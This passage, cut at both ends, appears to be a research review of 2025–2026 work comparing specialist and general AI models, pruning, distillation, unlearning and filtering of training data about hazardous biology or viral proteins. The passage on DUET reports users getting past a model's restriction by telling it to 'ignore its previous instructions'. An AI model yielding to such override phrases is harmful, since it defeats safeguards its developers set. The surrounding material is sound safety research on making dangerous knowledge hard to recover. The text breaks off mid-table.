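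These two models show that a small model can be excellent at mathematics without being equally good at everything else. Both had broad pretraining, so they don't show that a model can reach this level without it. The general model that VibeThinker beat, DeepSeek-R1, was no longer among the best when VibeThinker came out. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 100% on the same competition for GPT-5.2, a general model that OpenAI released a month after VibeThinker.

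### General models adapted to a field

Several comparisons from 2026 pit language models adapted to one field against the best general ones.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. A typical question asks what an image of a gel or a graph of a spectrum shows, and what it doesn't show. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best specialist scored 29.0%, and the best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

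All four specialists belong to the Intern-S family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so they provide little more evidence than a single model would. Many of the general models ran at their highest reasoning setting. Han and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes several of those models. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. Misreading images was the most common cause of mistakes, accounting for a third of the median model's errors. SEE may therefore test image reading as much as chemistry, and a specialist that reads images better might do well.

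*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with two that Chinese researchers had adapted for education. The specialists scored 76.4 and 77.0 overall, and the general models scored 81.7 to 83.7. But the overall score averages four parts, one of which tests general capability, including competition mathematics. The specialists did worst there, as one might expect. On practical teaching, such as explaining a concept or guiding a student through a problem, they scored 87.5 and 87.3, ahead of two general models and behind five. They came last at judging what would be best for a pupil's development, though no model did very well on that part.

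The education models are also built on an older general model. Jiang and colleagues report that within months of the education models' release, general models had matched or passed those models' scores in education through ordinary updates. They didn't test the base model without its training in education, so their results don't show whether that training helped.

*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, using 204 questions without images from an American astronomy olympiad. Another model graded each answer as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0).

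| Model | Kind | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.708 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 0.120 |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 0.101 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | Astronomy | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.017 |

GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the best specialist, but AstroSage 70B was built from Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Lama and colleagues compared each specialist with a general model of similar size and found gains in two cases out of three. AstroSage 70B beat the general Llama of the same size by 0.07. The gain for AstroSage 8B is doubtful, because they compared it with a version of Llama that scored only 0.017, lower than a Llama model with an eighth as many parameters. AstroSage 8B scored slightly below Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions.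 The clearest benefit of adaptation in this study is therefore about 0.07, while GPT-5.5 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 0.45, so a better general base mattered much more than training in astronomy.

Intern-S1-Pro is one of the four "specialists" on SEE, but Zou and colleagues, who built it, treated it as the generalist in their own comparison. It has a trillion parameters and trained on general text as well as more than 100 kinds of scientific task. They compared it with a much smaller biology model on 21 tasks, such as predicting from a protein's sequence how brightly it will glow. Both models learned from the same underlying data, although Zou and colleagues had rewritten it in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 and the biology model 39.2.

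This result is weaker evidence for general models than it seems, because Intern-S1-Pro was not only broader but also larger, and had better-written data. Nearly half of its net lead comes from two of the 21 tasks. Without them, Intern-S1-Pro would average 50.0 and the biology model 42.2. The biology model did better on four tasks, including recognising families of RNA molecules, where it scored 63.1 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.5.

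Zou and colleagues also tested leading general models on the same set of biology tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, less than a third of the small specialist's 39.2. The general models were far stronger at almost everything else, but they had not been trained to predict properties from long strings of letters representing DNA or protein. On these tasks, the right training data mattered more than size or generality, and the model that had all three scored highest.

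Intern-S1-Pro did run into the conflict between tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about. Scientific data and ordinary text interfered with each other in training. Its developers put different standing instructions before each to tell the model which kind to expect, and they report that this reduced the interference.

### When specialists win

Specialists have the largest advantage on data that is rare in general models' training. Intern-S1-Pro was far ahead on biological sequences and on measurements taken over time, such as recordings of heartbeats or animal calls. On one time-series task it scored 99.5, while the best general model scored 72.5. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for processing these signals, which the other models received as text or pictures. In education, by contrast, general models have probably already been trained on most of the useful material. Jiang and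 colleagues suggest that a stronger general model may then gain little from specialised training.

Specialisation also works better when answers can be checked. Jiang and colleagues argue that its benefits have lasted longest in mathematics, programming and clinical diagnosis, where developers can easily tell whether an answer is right and train the model to give more right answers. There is no agreed way to score responses to a struggling pupil. A reliable check also helps a weak model after training, because the model can try repeatedly and discard its failures. A small prover that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a theorem has an 81% chance of finding a proof within 32 attempts, and the proof checker Lean will reject the invalid ones. Lesson plans have no automatic check of this kind, so a teacher who received 32 from a poor model would have to read them all.

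Evidence from cybersecurity fits this explanation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on programs that test computer systems by attacking them with permission. Some researchers had built software around a language model for one type of attack, limiting the actions the model could take and adding a program to verify success. This made the tests more efficient, but mostly within narrow classes of task. The evidence concerns the software around a model more than the model itself, so it shows only that limits and checks like these can help with a well-defined job.

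Cost can favour a specialist even when a general model is more accurate. The arithmetic needed to produce a token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use. Intern-S1-Pro uses 22 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so Mini-Enedina needs only about one six-hundredth as much arithmetic per token. If building a specialist costs F, and each query costs c on a general model and s on the specialist, the specialist becomes cheaper after

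n = F / (c − s)

queries. A specialist that costs $8,000 to make and saves a fifth of a cent per query pays for itself after four million queries. A factory that inspects parts all day might reach that number, while an astronomer would not. The calculation assumes that the two models are equally good, or that the difference doesn't matter for the job.

An organisation can also run a small model on its own computers. Lama and colleagues mention control over data and repeatable results as reasons to choose an open astronomy model over GPT-5.5. But small general models offer the same benefits. GPT-OSS 20B, an open general model from OpenAI, has less than a third as many parameters as AstroSage 70B and scored 0.328 in astronomy, almost the same as AstroSage. When Claude graded the answers instead of GPT-5, the general model scored higher, at 0.488 to 0.363.

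### The best system and the necessary one

Results like those from SEE and the astronomy olympiad are useful to a buyer who wants to know which model works best today, but they are much weaker evidence that the tasks require a general model. Companies spend far more on general models than anyone spends on astronomy models, and specialist models are often built on base models that are a year or two old. If the same money had gone into a specialist, the ranking might be different.

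To find out whether a task needs breadth, researchers would have to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation and the same data from the field, and add general text for only one of them. None of the comparisons above does this. The biology comparison used nearly the same underlying data but models of different sizes. Mini-Enedina learned only from its field and had no matching model that also learned from general text.

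Systems with no general ability already predict protein structure, forecast storm tracks and play board games extremely well, so useful narrow AI is clearly possible for these jobs. Whether it is possible for jobs that begin with a request in ordinary language is still an open question. VibeThinker and Goedel-Prover-V2 both start from broadly pretrained models, which suggests that broad pretraining is at least a convenient starting point. But their developers chose it partly because good general bases are free to download, so their choice doesn't show that it is necessary. A finished model also doesn't have to keep everything its base could do.

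A task that needs breadth may need only a limited amount of it. Nearly half of the questions on SEE cover more than one of its three sciences, and all the models averaged 32.0% on these and 38.6% on the rest. A system for laboratory work might therefore need chemistry, biology, materials science and good vision, but nothing in the results suggests that it would also need to be good at persuasion or hacking.

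How far a specialist falls behind the best model also matters more than whether it falls behind. A company competing for customers may have to use the best model available, but a government that wanted to allow only narrow systems in some field could accept a somewhat worse specialist, as long as it was good enough for the work. On the astronomy questions, this would currently mean a large loss in performance, since the best specialist got less than half of GPT-5.5's grade. In hurricane forecasting it would mean no loss, because the narrow system is already the best one.

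## Turning a general model into a narrow one

VibeThinker and Goedel-Prover-V2 are good at mathematics, but both started as models with broad pretraining. If a model needs breadth only while it is learning a skill, developers could train a general model first and then remove whatever the job doesn't require. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines whether learning a narrow skill can require broad training, and whether developers can then move that skill into a smaller network without the general model's other abilities.

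### A skill that networks couldn't learn alone

For the first question, they invented a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each example is a string of control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit stands for a subtask with its own fixed set of task bits, and the network has to output the parity of all the task bits whose control bits are on. The examples don't label which task bits belong to which subtask.

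Suppose there are three control bits and nine task bits. Subtask 1 uses task bits 1, 4 and 8, subtask 2 uses 2, 5 and 6, and subtask 3 uses 3, 7 and 9. If the task bits are 101101001, the answers are:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1, 4, 8, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. Its answer is the parity of the answers to subtasks 1 and 2, which are 0 and 1 here, so a network that can already do both subtasks has a shortcut.

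The main experiment had 64 task bits, four simple subtasks of four bits each, and one composite task that used all sixteen subtask bits. When small networks trained on all five tasks, 27 of 40 learned the composite one within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion.

Parity is so hard to learn because any one bit can flip the answer, so a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits can still only guess. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks calculated the four small parities in their first hidden layer and combined them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse, as this explanation predicts, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But even these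 learned faster than networks trained on the composite task alone, so combining the small parities in a second layer can't be the only benefit of broader training.

This is an extreme form of mutualism, in which one skill can't develop at all without others. But the only other skills the networks needed to practice were the four components of the composite task, and a developer who knew the components of a useful skill could supply that practice without teaching anything else. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that real tasks may not have such strong effects, noting that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

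### How pruning and distillation work

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. The parts are often neurons, each of which combines many inputs into one number. To choose which neurons to remove, Michaud and colleagues gave each one an ablation score:

s = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|.

A neuron's score is the amount the loss rises when that neuron is removed, where the loss measures the network's error on the task to be kept. If the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the score is 0.30. If it rises only to 0.21, the score is 0.01. The neurons with the lowest scores are removed first. The method is crude, because two neurons that duplicate each other both get low scores even though removing both would do damage. Some further training on the task then repairs part of the harm caused by removing neurons.

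A network is easier to prune if each skill sits in a few neurons. To encourage this, the researchers trained some networks further on the wanted task with an extra penalty, called the group lasso:

penalty = λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron).

The sum runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a skill needs weights whose squares add up to 1. If the weights are spread evenly over four neurons, the squares in each neuron add up to 0.25, the square root of that is 0.5, and the total over the four neurons is 2. If the weights all belong to one neuron, the total is 1. Training therefore gathers the skill into fewer neurons, and shrinks the weights of neurons that the wanted task doesn't use towards zero.

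Distillation leaves the general network as it is and trains a second one, the student, to imitate its outputs. The student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p · log(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible output and q is the student's. It is zero when they match exactly. If the teacher gives three possible next words 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.20. Ordinary training would show the student only the one word that came next, while distillation also shows it how plausible the teacher found the others.

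### Handwritten digits and Python files

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch on two more realistic tasks. The first was recognising the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Each method had to produce a smaller network with 97% accuracy on the narrow task. For networks of a given size, pruning needed fewer training images than the other two methods. It was also the only method that could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, about 1% of the original 2,400.

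The second task was predicting the next token in Python files. The researchers started with Llama 3.2 1B, a general model with about a billion parameters. They removed between 50% and 95% of its neurons and at least half of its residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. They then trained what was left on Python. For comparison, they trained new networks of various sizes on the same kind of files, either from scratch or to imitate the larger Llama 3.1 8B. At the same size and with the same amount of Python data, the pruned models predicted Python substantially better than the new networks.

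This result shows that a developer who already has a general model saves a lot of data by reusing its weights, although those weights also hold the skills the developer wants to remove. It doesn't show that pruning is the better way to transfer a skill in general, because the pruned models had a head start. Meta had already trained Llama 3.2 1B on trillions of tokens, and the comparison counts only the data used afterwards, while the students began with random weights.

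### The unwanted skills that survived

In the parity experiments, the researchers could check what else survived pruning. They trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, each made up of three simple subtasks and their composite. They then pruned the networks to keep one composite task and lose the other, removing as many neurons as they could while ensuring they could still restore 98% accuracy on the task they wanted to keep.

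To test whether the unwanted composite task was gone, the researchers trained the pruned networks on it for 1,000 steps. That is too few for a network to learn such a task from scratch, so any recovery had to come from mechanisms that survived pruning. Many networks recovered part of the unwanted skill, but the results varied widely, and in some networks pruning alone removed it for good. In networks trained with the group penalty, the researchers couldn't recover the skill at any level of pruning.

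They didn't run this check on the digit and Python networks, which they tested only on the narrow task. So the experiments closest to real systems don't show whether the resulting networks were narrow. The pruned Llama might have lost everything except Python, or a little retraining might have restored other abilities, such as discussing Roman history.

### Why skills are hard to cut apart

Pruning a model down to one skill is harder because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation for these mixed responses, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature has to be a pattern across several neurons.

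A network with two neurons and three features shows the problem. Suppose feature A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), like three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. If a developer wants to keep only A, they can delete the second neuron, but B and C survive at half strength. Keeping B intact requires both neurons, so the developer can delete neither. Michaud and colleagues saw similar overlaps in their parity networks, where some neurons had high ablation scores for subtasks in both families.

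They also found that removing random parts of Llama worked about as well as removing the parts with the lowest scores. Choosing by score gave better results at first, but the advantage disappeared with retraining. In one comparison, the two versions ended with almost exactly the same loss, about 1.30. They concluded that Llama doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that their method can find. But the method was weak. Testing every neuron by removing it would take too long, so they estimated the scores from gradients. The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the residual stream, so choosing by score there was little better than choosing at random.

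Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, report clearer signs of specialisation. They took versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics or programming, and ranked neurons by how much more active they were on the specialty than on everyday conversation and questions about a passage. Removing the lowest-ranked tenth of neurons from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model lowered its GSM8K score from 94.5% to 92.2%, while removing the highest-ranked tenth destroyed its mathematical skill. Choosing neurons by rank always worked better than choosing them at random.

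That is compatible with the Llama result, because Siam and colleagues made the comparison before any retraining, and Michaud and colleagues also saw an advantage at that stage. Both results fit a network in which some neurons matter more than others for a skill, but the rest can take over after some retraining. The mathematics model also had little spare capacity. With 35% of its neurons removed, it scored 57.9%, and nearly all of its answers fell into endless repetition, often after it had already given the right result.

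### Removing experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which might make them easier to divide. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes removing 128 of the 256 experts in every layer of such a model, chosen mainly by how little they mattered for programming. Perplexity rose by 2% on code, from 5.38 to 5.49, and by 131% on general conversation, from 5.20 to 12.00. The model's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, stayed at about 89%, but its score on another programming test fell by 4.5 points.

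This is the best evidence here that a developer can cut a large general model down to one useful skill and mostly damage the others, but the result is still not a narrow system. A perplexity of 12 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%, compared with 19% before. A model with no ability to predict conversation would spread its probability across tens of thousands of tokens, so this one has kept most of its ability to predict ordinary language.

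Experts also don't divide neatly by subject. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that developers can remove about half of the experts with little loss in any subject if they use general text to choose which ones to remove. Much of what they remove may therefore be spare capacity, and they need text from the field they want to keep to confine the damage to other fields. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), specialisation lies in particular neurons within and across experts. Its method looks for one set of neurons that serves every field. Across six models, keeping three-quarters of the neurons preserved 90% to 98% of performance, but keeping half preserved only 44% to 88%.

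Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a model's generality comes from many separate mechanisms for separate tasks, it should be possible to extract the ones a job needs. If it comes from one unified algorithm, it may not be possible to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. These two possibilities are close to Burnham's contingent and deep worlds. The coding result suggests that the mechanisms are at least partly separate, since a single algorithm would be unlikely to lose so much ability in conversation and so little in programming.

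Pruning can also damage the skill it is meant to preserve in ways that a broad score hides. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) studied models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. As pruning increased, the models started getting the device or value wrong before they started getting the kind of action wrong. Such a model might correctly produce a command to change the temperature but send it to the wrong thermostat.

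### Networks with nothing to spare

The plan works only if the general model contains things that the job doesn't need. In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026) compressed networks that were narrow from the start. These have 5 to 7 million parameters and solve puzzles by applying the same small block of weights repeatedly. One network solved 69% of a set of very hard Sudokus and another solved 87% of a set of mazes. After the researchers removed a quarter of each network's structure, neither could solve any of the puzzles. Students with fewer than a million parameters, distilled from these networks, also solved none.

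The pruned maze network still got 86% of the individual squares right, and the student got 87%. These scores don't show partial success, because the path takes up only a small part of a maze and a network that copied the maze without marking any path would also get most squares right. On Sudoku, the share of correct squares fell from 88% to 50% after pruning and to 55% after distillation.

These figures come from a single run, and the pruned networks apparently were not retrained, although retraining rescued many networks in the parity experiments. The students were also at a disadvantage because they applied their block only once, while the originals worked by applying it repeatedly. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how well a large language model would work after the same treatment. They do show that a reasoning skill can depend on nearly all of a small network, and that a high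 share of correct steps can hide the loss of that skill.

### Specialists made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most common way to specialise a model, and it often unintentionally damages other skills. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the general model Qwen3-8B on questions and final answers from one field at a time. They compared training all the parameters with training only some of the layers. In the table, the score for other abilities is the average of five tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. The original model scored 42.2.

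| Field | Field score before | After full training | After training some layers | Other abilities after full training | Other abilities after training some layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 19.3 | 59.7 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 44.0 |
| Physics | 90.2 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 16.3 | 38.5 |
| Translation | 29.5 | 35.9 | 35.7 | 6.9 | 39.1 |

In chemistry, specialising seems to trade other abilities for the new skill. Full training tripled the model's score on the target task but reduced its other abilities by a fifth. It even lowered the score on more general chemistry questions, from 60.2 to 57.7. In physics and translation, full training did far more damage than gentler training but improved the target skill no more, so most of that damage was not necessary for learning the skill.

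Some of the ability may have been lost because the model mostly stopped reasoning at length before answering. Before full training on chemistry answers, 88% of its responses to chemistry questions contained one complete block of reasoning. Afterwards only 9% did, and those blocks were about a tenth as long. A model that no longer works through problems will do badly at mathematics even if it still knows the mathematics.

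Tu and colleagues then had each specialist write worked solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on them. These student models took on their teachers' strengths and weaknesses. Over 27 comparisons, the scores of specialists and students had a rank correlation of 0.96. The student of the fully trained chemistry specialist scored 40.6 in chemistry and 25.2 on the other abilities, which was even lower than its teacher's score. Solutions from a different model family, Intern-S1-mini, had similar effects. So a developer can pass on a specialist's narrowness through text alone, though these students started with all of Qwen3-8B's general skills and kept some of them. Among students of the fully trained specialists, the chemistry student kept 60% of the original score on the other tests, and the physics and translation students each kept about a third.

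Developers can also control how much a model forgets. When Tu and colleagues penalised the chemistry specialist for drifting from the original model, making the penalty ten times stronger lowered its chemistry score from 39.4 to 22.4 and raised its score on other abilities from 30.0 to 36.1. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with enough capacity can largely avoid forgetting if its training mixes the new data with text the model generated itself. Most of those experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer. Someone who wanted a narrow system could leave out these protections, but that would help only if forgetting actually removes a skill.

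### Whether lost skills are gone

Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning stops models from using skills long before they lose them. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped writing the other three forms, which they had used half the time. But when those forms appeared in a text, the models still treated them as equivalent to the three they still wrote and used them to predict what came next. They began to lose this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

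Halving the learning rate, the size of each training step, doubled the time until the models stopped writing the deleted forms and quadrupled the time until they stopped understanding them. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of understanding to random drift in the parameters, which continues after the behaviour has changed. They found a similar delay in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one. A developer who stops training as soon as an unwanted skill disappears from the outputs has probably stopped far too early to erase it.

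A model can even recover hidden knowledge without being retrained on it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model facts about two groups of fictional people. They then trained it only on facts about new people, for whom the answers resembled those for the second group. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined.

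Their explanation has three steps. First, the model represents all such facts in partly the same way, so learning the new ones pushes every representation in one direction, towards the new kind of answer. This hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. Second, the shared push interferes with learning to tell the new people apart, so training undoes it. Third, small changes to the representations of individual facts meanwhile accumulate, and these cause the permanent loss. When the researchers subtracted the shared push from the model's internal representations, the collapse disappeared.

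Pruning can hide knowledge too. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that models could answer before pruning, both with and without a list of options. After pruning, the models often failed to produce the answer on their own but still picked it from the list. A developer who tested only without the list would overestimate how much knowledge the model had lost.

Recovery after retraining is harder to interpret because the retraining could have taught the skill again or uncovered what was left of it. Siam and colleagues raised the most heavily pruned mathematics model's score from 57.9% to 73.8% with about 7,500 practice problems, but this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test is to compare how fast a model regains a skill with how fast a similar model that never had the skill learns it.

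### Leaving the old weights behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a comparison model on English only. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model. One student started as the bilingual model and the other started with random weights, and both ended up with nearly the same outputs as their teacher. When the researchers then trained the teacher and both students on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the other student was about as slow as the teacher. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still has a skill the other lacks.

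In practice, a developer has no ideal teacher for the model to imitate, so the researchers started with ordinary unlearning methods, which fine-tune a model to do badly on an unwanted subject. One method trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability whenever the text is Korean. On their own, these methods only suppressed the skill, and a little retraining brought it back. Distilling the suppressed model into a fresh student made the skill return much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as in a model that had never had it. The same approach also worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

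Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + αβ · random noise.

Here β sets the amount of noise. The student keeps all of the old weights when α is 0 and almost none as α approaches 1. The researchers then distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy. Larger values of α made the unwanted skill harder to recover but required more training to repair the wanted ones. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted material, while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

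The method worked less well on a real general model, Gemma 2 2B, when used to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge covered by WMDP. The model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU scores fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining.

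Distillation can also make it harder to talk a model out of a restriction. *DUET* (2026) starts with a teacher model instructed not to use its knowledge of Harry Potter, and trains a student to behave the same way without the instructions. Users could get round the teacher's restriction by telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but this worked much less well on the student. Resisting such a prompt is easier than resisting retraining, however, and doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

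Removing one subject from a general model is also a smaller change than making the model narrow, which means removing nearly everything except one subject. The closest equivalent for a narrow system would be a new student model trained only on a general teacher's outputs in a single field. Michaud and colleagues trained their distilled Python models this way. These models needed more data than the pruned Llama models to predict Python equally well, but they had no old weights that could retain other skills. A developer who cares mainly about safety might accept needing the extra data.

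## Leaving a dangerous subject out of a capable model

If most of the danger lies in one subject, a developer may not need a narrow system. A model could be good at nearly everything and still know very little about biological weapons. Developers can try to remove such knowledge from a finished model by pruning or distillation, or they can filter the relevant text out of the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

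### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a three-step data filter on the knowledge covered by WMDP's biology questions. These questions are about fairly harmless facts related to dangerous ones, so researchers use them as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The team was mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

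1. A large language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subject and picked out technical terms that ordinary text rarely contains. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178.
2. A program searched every document in the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, which had learned from nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the other 8% and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a threshold.

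On one set of labelled documents, the word search found 98% of the unwanted ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its word list included terms as broad as "bioinformatics". The classifier keeps many of these harmless documents from being removed. The whole process took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strict filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This took out 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% of those in a final phase of higher-quality text. For the milder filter, they used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 5.0%.

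| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on both biology tests. Filtering lowered the models' scores to about that level when they couldn't compare the answer options. When they could, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, but this may reflect clues in the options rather than knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

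Filtering did not clearly lower scores on the general tests. The milder filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on one reading test. There is no obvious reason why removing virology would improve reading, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model was also weak, scoring only 45% on MMLU, so the experiment compares a model that knew a little about the subject with models that knew almost nothing.

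Filtering was also hard to undo. Further training on the unwanted subject usually reverses unlearning within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, while the filtered models still lacked that knowledge afterward.

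300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that training on more would take little computing power. They think good training material may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

### Filtering single tokens

If a document about farming contains one sentence about disease, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the entire document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject.

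Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate how likely it is to be medical, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. They tried two ways of filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it. For the same loss of medical skill, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did.

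Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much computation filtering had wasted, as far as medicine was concerned:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered).

C(filtered) is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C(unfiltered) is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. These slowdowns correspond to much smaller increases in error, because prediction improves very slowly with computation. If a model's error is proportional to C^−0.05, a slowdown of 30 makes the error 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 makes it 56% higher.

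The effect on medical skill was still large. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. With token removal, answers to common health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other sciences and the humanities did not. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

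Document filtering was less durable here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model that had gone through unlearning. With token removal, the model needed 13 times as much. More thorough filtering therefore seems to make the ignorance last longer.

Rathi and Radford found that token removal made a model better at learning to refuse the removed subject, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might be bad at recognising it. After training to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It could tell medical text from other text but was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. The document-filtered model learned to refuse health questions much less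 well and also refused many ordinary requests.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers of specialist biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses by training it on excluded genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back.

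Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on filtered and unfiltered data. They used the design of ESM-2, which learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest of their four filters removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, 4.8% of the entries in the database. The second removed only the viral proteins, the third only those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the narrowest only those of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries.

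In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised perplexity on viral proteins by 17% and the narrowest by 11%. Perplexity on other proteins changed by less than 1% at every model size. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models predicted best. On some other families, filtering made almost no difference to predictions of what mutations do, because the unfiltered models were poor at those predictions too.

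Regaining the lost ability took little compute. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size at filling in hidden amino acids.

| Parameters | Computation needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs |
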